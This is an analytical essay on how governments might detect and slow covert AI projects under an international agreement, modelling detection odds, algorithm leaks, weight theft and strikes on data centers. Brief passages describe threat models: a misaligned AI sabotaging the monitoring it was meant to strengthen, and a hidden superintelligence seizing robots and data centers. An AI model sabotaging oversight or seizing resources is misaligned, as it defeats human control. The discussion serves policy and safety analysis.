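All this assumes that inspectors can trust the meters and enter the buildings, which is plausible for a private project in their own country. But a hostile state can falsify its utility records or generate power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, while the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

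### Staff and informants

People can expose a project that satellites and power meters miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work, partly because governments could start using them with little preparation. Whether a whistleblower comes forward depends on how many people are involved in the project and how loyal they are.

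The more people a covert project involves, the more likely it is to leak. If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people has a 92 percent chance of a leak that year, while a project with 50 people has a 22 percent chance.

Estimates of how many staff a hidden project needs depend on its size. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a network of tens of thousands of small sites, each of which technicians must visit, and concludes that its operators could never be sure nobody would report it. Parshall's 131 clusters would need only one or two full-time technicians, plus the electricians and building staff who might notice something odd.

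Scher and colleagues are optimistic about whistleblowers, because governments would probably adopt such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. But a secret state program can choose staff who don't share that worry and punish those who talk. The program may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, similarly expect that AI could replace some of the specialists a state would otherwise have to recruit for a secret nuclear program.

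### The chance of detection over one, three and ten years

Several weak signals can add up to a good chance of detection if investigators have enough time. Suppose an agency has the following chances of exposing a particular project in any given year:

- 5 percent from chip and financial records
- 5 percent from buildings and power use
- 5 percent from intercepted communications
- 10 percent from informants

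These numbers are invented for illustration. If the signals are independent, the project gets through a year undetected with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

The chance of detection within n years is then 1 − 0.77ⁿ, or 23 percent after one year, 54 percent after three and 93 percent after ten.

Baker and colleagues call their six approaches to verification "largely independent", but three of the six use features built into AI chips or devices attached to them, so they are of little help with chips that inspectors can't locate. The signals in the example could easily fail together. An underground site with its own generator is hidden from both satellites and power records, and a strict security service makes both leaks and careless messages less likely. In the worst case, the weaker signals reveal the project only when informants would have revealed it anyway, and the yearly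 chance of finding it is just 10 percent.

Detection results can also be correlated from one year to the next, because a project that hid well last year will probably hide well this year. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, with a 44 percent chance of exposure each year, and half are well hidden, with a 2 percent chance. The average chance of exposure in the first year is still 23 percent, but investigators soon catch most of the careless projects, leaving mostly well-hidden ones.

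| Assumption | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent signals | 23% | 54% | 93% |
| Weaker signals add nothing to informants | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| Half of projects careless, half well hidden | 23% | 44% | 59% |

This changes how much finding nothing should reassure a government. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a covert project. After ten years of fruitless searching, that chance should fall to about 2 percent if the signals and years are independent, but only to about 9 percent if half of such projects are well hidden.

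The example leaves out one way that signals can reinforce each other. An informant's rumor or a strange pattern in power use may prove nothing alone, but together they could justify an inspection. An agency that combines its evidence well could therefore do better than these figures, and combining evidence is one of the tasks where AI should be most useful.

### What better AI adds to the search

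Intelligence agencies already use software to look for illegal purchases in trade, financial and shipping data, as Allison and Herzog describe. A leader with better AI, and enough chips to run many copies of it, could examine every satellite image and shipping record instead of a sample. It could also get new information by breaking into a rival's networks. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and may undermine the security of electronic communications. But the article expects AI to flood the world with disinformation and noise, and concludes that human sources will become more important.

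Better analysis can't recover data that nobody collected. If no one recorded where a batch of chips went in 2025, a smarter system in 2028 has no record to search. A satellite photograph of a warehouse roof doesn't show what is inside, however carefully AI examines it. A project can also protect its plans from hacking by keeping them off any network that outsiders can reach. This is harder for a project that splits its training among many sites, since the sites have to exchange updates.

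The earlier example can also be used to compare access to data with better AI. Suppose the rival is a state that shares no power data, hides its chips in ordinary-looking buildings and bought them before anyone kept records. That leaves only intercepted communications and informants, and the yearly chance of detection falls from 23 to 14.5 percent. If better AI doubles the chance of a useful interception from 5 to 10 percent, the yearly chance of detection rises to 19 percent. Restoring the two missing sources without improving the AI would bring it back to 23 percent. To match that through interception alone, AI would have to raise the chance of a useful interception from 5 to about 14 percent.

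A lead in AI research may also take years to reach inspectors. Allison and Herzog warn that promising algorithms can go unused at inspection agencies because of bureaucracy, testing requirements and governments' concerns about sovereignty and secrecy. These agencies have tended to improve suddenly after a crisis. For example, international inspectors gained broader powers after the 1991 discovery of a large secret nuclear program in Iraq that they had largely missed.

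The rival can use AI too, to plan its purchases or disguise its activities. Allison and Herzog express the contest as a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Allison and Herzog model how a state's ability to hide a nuclear program (P) and the world's ability to detect one (D) change over time. They start P at 20 and D at 50 because experts generally think detection is ahead today. The numbers have no units, and the model is meant to clarify the problem, not to predict anything. In their simulations, P rises quickly as commercial AI improves, while D rises in steps. If AI projects follow the same pattern, general progress in AI could make hidden projects harder to find even while the leader stays ahead. The leader's advantage matters only where its AI helps the search more than the rival's AI helps concealment.

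### Whether much stronger AI would change this

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about later systems. In AI 2040, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and ways to verify what AI systems are doing without exposing private information. Reliable lie detectors would give inspectors new evidence, not just faster analysis of old evidence. Inspectors could ask a country's chip buyers, engineers and officials whether they knew of a secret project, and one honest answer from a well-placed official could be enough to reveal it.

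Stronger AI could also make intensive searches routine. Scher and Thiergart cite a description of today's most ambitious state hacking operations as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They think such an operation might involve 100,000 AI workers once AI reaches the level of human experts. They raise this as a threat to the security of monitoring systems, but a leader could use a similar workforce to look for hidden projects.

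This is a good reason not to assume that today's limits are permanent. Still, lie detectors are useful only if governments let inspectors question the right people, and a state with something to hide may refuse. A refusal would be suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart also warn that very advanced AI might find new ways to make chips outside the monitored supply chain, and that a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) could sabotage the monitoring it was supposed to strengthen. They think inspectors would need new methods in a world with superintelligence, and that trying to design those methods now is probably futile.

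### Which lead predicts detection

None of the three measures of a lead predicts detection well. Capability thresholds come closest, provided they describe abilities needed for the search. A government is more likely to find a project if its AI can break into guarded networks or reliably tell when an official is lying. AI that automates AI research helps only indirectly, by producing such abilities sooner.

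A lead measured in months mainly gives investigators more time. In the example with four independent signals, extending the lead from one year to three raises the chance of finding the project in time from 23 to 54 percent. With a one-year lead, doubling the success rate of every signal except informants would raise that chance to only 34 percent. The extra time helps much less if the project is well hidden.

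A larger lead in effective compute can mean that a covert rival is harder to find. A rival with 1,000 chips is further behind than an otherwise identical rival with 100,000, but it is also much harder to find. Better predictors of detection are the rival's physical size, measured in chips, sites and staff, and how much access inspectors have. Governments can influence both without improving their AI. AI 2040's estimate of hidden compute assumes that China starts diverting chips only a year before the deal, so a country that started earlier might hide more. Registering chips now would probably do more to expose a future covert project than extending the leader's advantage by a few months.

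## Staying far enough ahead of a covert project

The danger from an undetected covert project depends on how fast it progresses and how capable its AI must be to do serious harm. AI 2040 predicts that a hidden project would progress slowly because it would have few chips. But it could progress much faster than predicted if it can copy the authorized projects' methods.

### Why a year of work could take a decade

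In AI 2040, the agreement takes full effect in 2030, about a year before unrestrained companies would have built superintelligence. One branch follows a secret Chinese project that keeps going. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement inferred that the secret project would not reach TED-AI, the top-expert milestone, until about 2043, and asked why a year of work should take more than ten years when the authorized companies publish all their research.

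The reply was that the project's 500,000 H100e are far too few, since the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The AI Futures Project also estimates that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. The size of the disadvantage depends on the comparison:

| Covert project compared with | Its disadvantage in compute |
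|---|---|
| All the world's AI chips | 400-fold |
| All chips used for AI research | 200-fold |
| A leading company before the deal | About 30-fold |

The 400-fold and 200-fold ratios compare the project with everyone else combined. The 30-fold ratio is smaller because it compares the project with a single leading company, which had only a fraction of the world's chips. If the covert project has 500,000 H100e, a 30-fold ratio means the leading company had about 15 million. If the project has 1.5 million, which is AI 2040's median estimate, the company had about 45 million.

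The 30-fold ratio best answers the reader's question, since the year of work in question is a year of one leading company's work. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of AI 2040 by Tom Davidson, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. That means speed grows roughly with compute to the power of 0.7. If the same rule holds for a project with less compute, it is slower by a factor of

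30^0.7 ≈ 11

A year of work then takes about 11 years, close to the scenario's result. With the 200-fold ratio it would take about 41 years, so a government that chose the wrong comparison could be far too confident.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. The project would have to both stay hidden and move fast enough. If it had a 40 percent chance of staying hidden that long, for example, the 10 percent estimate would imply that one in four hidden projects got there in time. The group puts the chance that the agreement itself dissolves or becomes significantly weaker before 2040 at about 50 percent.

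These estimates assume the deal starts about a year before AI can do all of a company's coding. The AI Futures Project would worry much more about covert projects if governments waited until after that point. A hidden project would then start with AI that could already do much of its research.

### How long a project with fixed chips needs

A simple calculation separates the effect of the starting gap from the effect of better algorithms. Suppose a covert project can't get more chips and needs G times its current effective compute to reach some set level of capability. If its algorithms become a times as efficient every year, the number of years it needs is

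t = ln G / ln a

| Increase needed | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 7.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 30-fold | 8.4 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 200-fold | 13 years | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |

The slowest rate is plausible for a project that works mostly alone. In a discussion of a complete shutdown of AI development, the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project that makes its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040, or about 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year as the historical trend for the whole field. A tenfold yearly gain from algorithms alone would be extraordinary and probably require automated research or a large supply of stolen methods.

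Leaked algorithms can matter more than the size of the starting gap. A covert project that needs to close a 200-fold gap would take about 13 years if it improved 1.5-fold a year, but less than five if leaks raised that rate to threefold. To save as much time by starting with more chips, it would have to shrink the gap to about sevenfold, which means hiding almost 30 times as many chips. To restore the 13 years after such a leak through a larger starting gap alone, the leader would need a gap of more than a million-fold.

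A single theft can also be valuable. Stealing a method that makes training ten times as efficient saves a slow project 5.7 years, but only one year for a project that already makes its training ten times as efficient every year.

Chips also wear out, which hurts slow projects most. One reader of AI 2040 understood that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If a covert project lost a fifth of its remaining chips every year and could not replace them, a 200-fold increase would take about 29 years if its algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year. If they improved threefold a year, it would take about six years, only about a year longer than without the losses.

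The calculation treats better algorithms as a perfect substitute for chips. Some methods work well only in very large training runs, so a small project may gain less from a leak than the formula implies.

A covert project can also reach a given capability level without catching the leader, who may have advanced in the meantime. Davidson calculates from AI 2040's projections that the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If both sides used the same algorithms and the covert project kept the same chips, its 200-fold disadvantage would grow to 2-million-fold. It could still build an AI as good as the best one of 2030, but it couldn't run many copies or match what the authorized projects had built since.

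### How the leader's methods reach a covert project

Under AI 2040, companies have to publish how they train their models, so that governments and outside scientists can check for dangers and spot abuses of power. The AI Futures Project accepts that any covert project would therefore immediately learn how to train a newly discovered type of AI. To limit the damage, regulators steer companies toward improving their models by using more chips, an approach a covert project can't copy.

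Slowing authorized projects can protect a lead better than partial secrecy. Suppose a covert project improves its algorithms 1.2-fold a year on its own and also gets any improvements the authorized projects don't keep secret. If the authorized projects improve threefold a year and keep half of each year's doublings secret, the covert project needs 7.2 years for a 200-fold improvement. If they improve only 1.5-fold a year but publish everything, it needs nine years.

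This works only if governments can slow the search for better algorithms. The AI Futures Project hoped that compulsory publication would help, because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. But publication also attracts researchers, who like credit for their work. When a podcast host raised this, a member of the group agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

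One reader doubted that regulators could cut the pace by more than half. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. American officials take months to realize that the dataset made the company's AI smarter, and by then several competitors have copied it. At a threefold yearly pace, a 200-fold catch-up takes 4.8 years. Halving the number of doublings per year would lengthen that to 9.6 years, which would be useful but might still fall short of the decade or more AI 2040 counts on.

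Some methods are much harder to pass on than others. A new model design or training formula can fit in a paper, but a huge collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning can't, nor can software tailored closely to particular chips. Davidson suggests that authorized projects favor methods that work only at large scale, and that they design their software and hardware together so that the best software would run very inefficiently on a covert project's chips.

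Spies can obtain what companies don't publish, including practical knowledge of how to train a model. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) argued that China's reasons for stealing AI were limited until recently but are growing. Leading models now give their users an advantage in cybersecurity. Because Anthropic does not make Claude Mythos generally available, China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which make them more attractive targets. Withholding a model can therefore slow imitators who would have learned from its answers, but it also gives a capable state more reason to steal it.

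Companies may not be able to stop that state. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez, Kokotajlo reported that security experts at major AI companies assume China has already penetrated them and could take anything it really wanted. This is a secondhand account of what staff believe and doesn't show that any particular theft occurred, but it is a reason to doubt a plan that relies on ten years of secrecy.

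Stealing a trained model's weights is the most abrupt kind of leak, because the covert project reaches that model's level immediately and the catch-up formula no longer determines how long that takes. But with a 200th of the authorized projects' research compute, the covert project could run only a 200th as many copies.

The data centers in AI 2040 limit this risk by restricting network traffic so tightly that sending out a model's weights would take decades. Stretching the transfer of a 10-terabyte model to 20 years would require capping outbound traffic at about 16 kilobytes a second. A data center that serves millions of customers must send out far more than that in ordinary answers. The cap is easier to apply to sites used only for research, while other sites would need some way to tell answers from smuggled weights.

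Distillation can leak capability too. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that China's military published over three years, and concludes that the military is buying models distilled from American ones or trained on American compute. This is direct evidence that distilled capability can reach a state's security services through ordinary purchases. A covert project in the same state might get it the same way.

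A covert project could also pose as a customer and use authorized AI for its research. The AI Futures Project thinks monitoring would make this very hard to do undetected. But its plan lets customers keep the privacy they have today, so the monitoring would have to detect forbidden research without exposing other customers' work.

Several of these channels slow down when the leader does. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot China’s AI Ambitions* attributes China's success in AI partly to foreign partnerships and Western open-source technology, as well as to theft, smuggling and forced transfers. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, a covert project would also slow down a lot when the authorized projects stop producing things to copy. It would then have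 to make its own discoveries, which is the work its shortage of chips hinders most.

### A breakthrough that needs few chips

All these estimates assume that AI will keep needing a lot of compute. One critic of AI 2040 expects researchers to discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks progress toward such an algorithm depends on people experimenting with small models. Byrnes expects that once someone develops it, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

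The AI Futures Project replies that big discoveries that work with far less compute than leading companies use have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success. Another participant in the discussion adds that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which fits the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on the transformer.

A low yearly chance still adds up during a long agreement. If such a breakthrough had a 2 percent chance each year, it would have an 18 percent chance within ten years. Breakthroughs may also come more often than they have in the past. The AI Futures Project says it would worry more if its plan greatly increased the effort spent on such discoveries. But the plan later puts billions of expert-level AIs to work on research, including AI alignment. The AIs work in monitored data centers, and regulators could forbid this line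 of research, but a finding made for another purpose might still lead to such a breakthrough.

Critics want governments to restrict the publication of such ideas. One version of the proposal would place Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. This arrangement could keep the breakthrough secret from thousands of smaller groups. But as a reader pointed out, both governments would still learn of it, and they are the organizations best able to run a large covert project.

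One reader raised a related objection by comparing the covert project's chips with human brains. The reader assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that an H100 can do at least as much. On those assumptions, a project with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s could run at least 1.5 million simulated brains at normal speed, or 15,000 at 100 times normal speed. At the faster speed, it could give a simulated child 25 years of experience in three months, copy the resulting adult, and train the copies in thousands of different specialties.

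The brain comparison is a good reason not to treat 1.5 million H100e as a physically safe amount, but it is weak evidence about how soon a covert project could use them this way. OpenAI already has about 1.7 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate and has not built such a simulated brain, because it lacks the algorithm. If someone found the algorithm, though, the 30-fold and 200-fold ratios would offer little protection, since even the smaller side would have far more compute than it needed.

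### What happens to the lead if the agreement fails

Davidson's main worry about AI 2040 is "dry tinder", meaning that an agreement could store up progress that someone later releases all at once. Software progress stops just short of an intelligence explosion while companies keep building data centers. Each tenfold increase in compute would make an explosion about five times as fast. With 100 times the compute in 2033, it would run about 25 times as fast as in 2030, and by 2040 about 600 times as fast. If an explosion would have taken a year without the agreement, it would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

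Forbidden algorithms also accumulate, because companies in AI 2040 may study and publish methods that regulators then forbid them to use. Anyone who broke the agreement, or a covert project that never obeyed the rules, could adopt all of these methods at once. The authorized projects could have 200 times the covert project's compute and still be barred from some of the best methods it uses.

A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that more chips would not shorten some delays, such as a week's wait for an experiment's result. Squeezing a year of progress into a day would require researchers to avoid almost every such delay immediately, without time to test whether their shortcuts work. If a tenth of the year was unavoidable waiting, the same progress would take at least five weeks even with unlimited compute. Other governments would then have much longer than a day to agree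 on a response, but still very little time.

The warning also makes an authorized project that secretly breaks the rules a more important rival than a covert project with hidden chips. The covert project needs years to catch up, but the authorized one already has a large data center, the latest models and all the published research. To deter such violations, AI 2040 relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centers. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the deal breaks down, countries should lose the compute built since it began, so that they return roughly to where they started.

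Davidson is not sure which plan is safer, but he leans toward the opposite one, in which governments stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Breaking that agreement would bring a smaller sudden gain. But because algorithms leak, unlike chips, his plan would make a covert project more dangerous even as it made the authorized projects less dangerous. He concedes this and hopes better security and hard-to-copy algorithms would reduce the leaks. He also argues that governments could switch to adding chips if his plan went badly, whereas destroying valuable data centers once they were built would be much harder politically.

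### Outgrowing a rival

A leader might also turn an early AI advantage into an economy so large that rivals can no longer compete. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines such an advantage as a gap between leader and follower that keeps widening and increasingly limits what the follower can do about it. A large gap alone is not enough, because copying and trade might be closing it.

The report models two rival blocs and three ways a lead in AI can reinforce itself. Better AI can speed up further AI development. Widespread use can produce data that improves the models, which leads to more use. Income from AI can pay for more chips, which bring in more income even if the technology spreads to the rival.

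*Decisive Economic Advantage* summarizes its author's results from running the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. It counts the leader as having a decisive economic advantage if its income reaches 100 times the follower's and the gap is still widening. This happened in 40 to 60 percent of runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and how easily capital could adjust. Self-improving AI played a part in 96 percent of these cases. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached the threshold through economic accumulation alone, almost always by reinvesting in chips.

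The process took a median of about ten years with self-improving AI (though some runs took only three) and about 14.5 years without it. The percentages describe the range of assumptions the author chose, so they are not probabilities that this will happen. The model also leaves out alliances and military power.

Scott Alexander gives a simple example in *Introducing Plan A*. If the American economy grows 150 percent a year and China's grows 100 percent, then the ratio between them changes over ten years by a factor of

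(2.5 / 2)^10 ≈ 9.3

Both economies grow enormously, but the ratio of America's economy to China's rises to about nine times its starting value. At these rates, the ratio would take about 21 years to change 100-fold. With ordinary growth rates of 5 and 3 percent, it would change by only 21 percent in ten years.

Accelerating growth can widen the gap in size between two economies while the gap in time stays the same, as with the two cars in Kokotajlo's comparison. If a country follows the leader's path exactly one year late, the leader's economy is 3 percent larger than the follower's when growth is 3 percent a year, and two and a half times as large when growth reaches 150 percent. If the leader's economy doubled every month for a year, it would be about 4,000 times as large.

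A covert project could have caught up long before this happened. With leaked algorithms that improve threefold a year, it would take 4.8 years to increase its effective compute 200-fold. In that time, Alexander's faster-growing economy would gain less than a threefold advantage over its rival. Economic growth helps a leader more against a slow project, and it can also pay for inspectors, secure computers and stockpiles of medical equipment.

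A state that expects to be outgrown may even be more likely to start a covert project. In RAND's model, the follower does better with a weak response early than with a strong one later. An effort to slow the leader's AI and limit its expansion prevented more than 90 percent of the advantages based on accumulation, even when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. It prevented only 12 percent of those based on an intelligence explosion. A state that expects to fall behind therefore has a reason to act before the gap is obvious, and a secret AI project is one way to do so.

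AI 2040 tries to remove this motive by limiting economic growth as well as AI. Countries confine AI-driven industry to zones the others can monitor, and they agree that no economy may more than double in a year. This keeps the leader from getting too far ahead economically, but it also takes away one of the advantages the leader might have used against a cheater.

### Dangers that a lead does not remove

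A lead protects best against dangers that depend on relative strength. An army that would have won a war last year may lose this year if its opponent has improved faster. The same applies to rivals competing for markets, or to a hacker whose target patches its software before the attack. In such contests, a covert project can become much more capable and still be harmless if the authorized projects have improved even more.

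Other dangers depend on a project's absolute level of capability. Once a project's AI can help design a pathogen that spreads easily and kills many people, a better AI elsewhere doesn't make the pathogen less deadly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he mostly expects well-funded defenders with better AI to beat criminals and terrorists, but he makes an exception for biological weapons. A single engineered pathogen might be very hard or impossible to stop, even for defenders with much more money and much better AI. Alexander adds mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize these organisms.

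A larger lead doesn't help by itself, because the leader's capability does not appear in the catch-up formula. The time a covert project needs depends on its own starting point, its rate of improvement and the level required for harm. If designing a pathogen required only a 20-fold increase in effective compute, instead of the 200-fold increase needed for some more general ability, a project improving threefold a year would be dangerous in 2.7 years. The leader could become 1,000 times more capable in the meantime without delaying that date, and leaks of its discoveries would bring the date forward.

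The leader can delay the danger by using its AI to build defenses that raise the AI capability an attacker needs. Suppose air filters, rapid tests and vaccines double the effective compute required for a successful attack every year. The project improving threefold a year would then close the gap by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and would need 7.4 years instead of 2.7 to reach the required level. A project improving 1.5-fold a year would never reach it. Kokotajlo worries that for some pathogens, no affordable defense would raise the requirement this quickly, or at all.

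Uncontrolled superintelligence is harder to classify. If a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe from a single hidden computer, for example by designing self-replicating machines that need no factory, the first covert project to build one would be dangerous no matter how far ahead everyone else was. But if it first needed robots, weapons and many more chips, the strength of the rest of the world would matter. One reader of AI 2040 argues that other countries would notice this build-up and bomb it.

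The same reader thinks AI 2040's rapid growth could make a hidden superintelligence more dangerous. By the late 2030s, the scenario's world has vast data centers and huge numbers of robots. A covert project that built an AI smarter than anyone else's might find a way to seize a few percent of them, far more than it could build in secret. There would be much less to seize in a world that had dismantled its chip industry.

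The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project would be more dangerous under a full shutdown. In AI 2040, a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage because authorized companies have far more compute and AI as good as top human experts. If everyone else had stopped, the same project might by 2040 be a few years from automating AI research, with nobody ahead of it. The reader who favors dismantling the chip industry replies that spies would have an over 70 percent chance of finding the project first, and that governments willing to destroy their own chip factories would also be willing to bomb the project.

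## Disabling a rival project

A government that finds a covert project may be able to stop it by force, but it needs more than a better AI model. It has to know exactly where the project is and have a way into it. The damage must outlast attempts to repair it, and the government's leaders must be willing to accept the risk of retaliation. A lead in AI helps a lot with gaining access but much less with the risk of retaliation.

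Disabling a rival project sometimes requires no capability lead. If a private project's host government wants it stopped, police can seize its chips. Projects that a state protects are harder to disable.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs a more exact location than an inspector does. If intelligence narrows a covert project to one of ten warehouses, inspectors can visit all ten, but an air force that bombs all ten destroys nine ordinary businesses. The attacker also has to know what a site is for. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends inspections partly so that states don't sabotage data centers that only run consumer services.

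The same paper ranks attacks on AI projects by how far they escalate a conflict. Spying comes lowest, followed by hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and wider hostilities. Hidden sabotage resembles Stuxnet, the malware designed to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, but they mostly mean huge projects that rivals already know about. A covert project can be much smaller and keep its computers offline.

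Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours about two problems with hacking a nuclear command network that would also apply to hacking a hidden data center. Attackers can't test their software on the real target, only on a replica built from incomplete knowledge. They also need lasting access, which the defender may discover. Better AI could find weaknesses faster, but it would still need a way to reach computers with no outside connection.

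How long the damage lasts depends on what the attacker destroys. A project that loses a trained model can restore it from a backup. Chips are much harder to replace in secret. If a project cannot replace them, it has to make up the loss with better algorithms, and the catch-up formula gives the delay:

| Share of chips destroyed | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
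|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| Nine-tenths | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |

The same raid therefore delays a project much less if the project is improving quickly. Repeated attacks can help only if they come often enough. If each one sets the project back by four months of work and the attacker needs a year to get back in, the project still advances by eight months of work every year.

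| Requirement | What better AI adds | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact location | Faster analysis, access to secret records | Evidence that nobody collected |
| A way in | Better hacking | Offline computers, guarded buildings |
| Lasting damage | Better choice of targets, faster repeat attacks | Backups and spare chips at other sites |
| Tolerable retaliation | Perhaps stronger defenses, after years of building | Nuclear weapons that survive an attack |

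### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949. The United States never used this lead of four years and six weeks to stop the secret Soviet project.

For most of that time they had few bombs. The table compares the stockpile figures that the Department of Energy released in 1993 with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, and also shows what American intelligence expected of the Soviet program.

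| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Intelligence estimate of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | Most probably mid-1953 |

Even these numbers overstate what the Air Force could have used. In April 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Factories began making the first mass-produced model in March 1949, only five months before the Soviet test.

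The intelligence estimates come from Steury (2005), *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, an article in the agency's own journal. The analysts' forecasts became more precise but less accurate as they studied the question further. In July 1948 they gave 1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one 14 months later. The analysts repeated their estimate five days before the test and, according to the National Security Archive, again three weeks after it, three days before President Truman announced it. According to War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and Truman thought they would never succeed.

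The analysts should have been worried when an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The whole United States made three to five tons a year, and the only use for that much pure calcium was producing uranium metal. The plant's output was enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts believed prewar geological surveys suggesting that the Soviets didn't have enough ore for that.

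Better analysis, by people or by AI, might have corrected this mistake, but it would not necessarily have identified a target. Shipping records traced the calcium to a uranium plant near Moscow, but the plutonium for the test came from a reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, in what the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* calls a "once-secret city".

The analysts also based their Soviet timetable on America's experience. Steury points out that this ignored several Soviet advantages, including published information, German scientists, espionage and the certainty that a bomb could work. The Lyncean Group says that, because of espionage, the first Soviet bomb may have closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki. A follower that can steal designs and skip dead ends may need much less time than the leader did.

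### Why the United States did not attack

Americans did discuss attacking the Soviet Union first, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on it. In 1950, Time's *Background For War* gave the main argument for preventive war, that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it violated a powerful American ideal of never striking first.

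In April 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* considered four policies, including war, and favored a rapid military and economic build-up. It said the United States could strike a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war. But it also said the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force an agreement on Moscow.

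The Soviet Union could retaliate without matching the American arsenal. The Joint Chiefs believed that in a war in 1950, Soviet forces could immediately set out to overrun most of Western Europe (*NSC 68*, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*). Winter-Levy writes that American leaders also didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and didn't want to start another war.

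The United States' four-year lead in atomic weapons was much less useful than it sounds, because building enough bombs took most of that time and American leaders thought they had longer than they did. Even an absolute lead in capability, when only the United States had bombs, did not remove the threat of a Soviet invasion of Europe.

An AI lead would differ from the US atomic monopoly in ways that help the attacker. A company can copy a trained model onto thousands of chips far faster than a factory can build bombs. Leaders would also find it easier to approve a cyberattack that damages computers and kills nobody than an atomic bombing. And a covert project might be in a country that, unlike the Soviet Union, has no large army to retaliate with.

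Theft could end an AI lead much more suddenly than the US nuclear monopoly ended, because a rival needs only chips to run a stolen model. After Soviet spies stole a bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors.

### Projects that a nuclear state protects

Nuclear deterrence is the main obstacle to disabling a project in a country with nuclear weapons. It depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of the country's weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power to coerce Russia on matters Russia cares about enough. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and can't coerce it much either. An AI lead that only makes a country richer would leave it with similarly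 limited power over nuclear-armed rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the attacker's problem as a formula. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of success is at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, D is the damage from nuclear war, and I is the cost of attacking. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With a 50 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth 102, slightly more than the catastrophe the attacker is risking. At 90 percent it must be worth about 12, and at 99 percent about 2.

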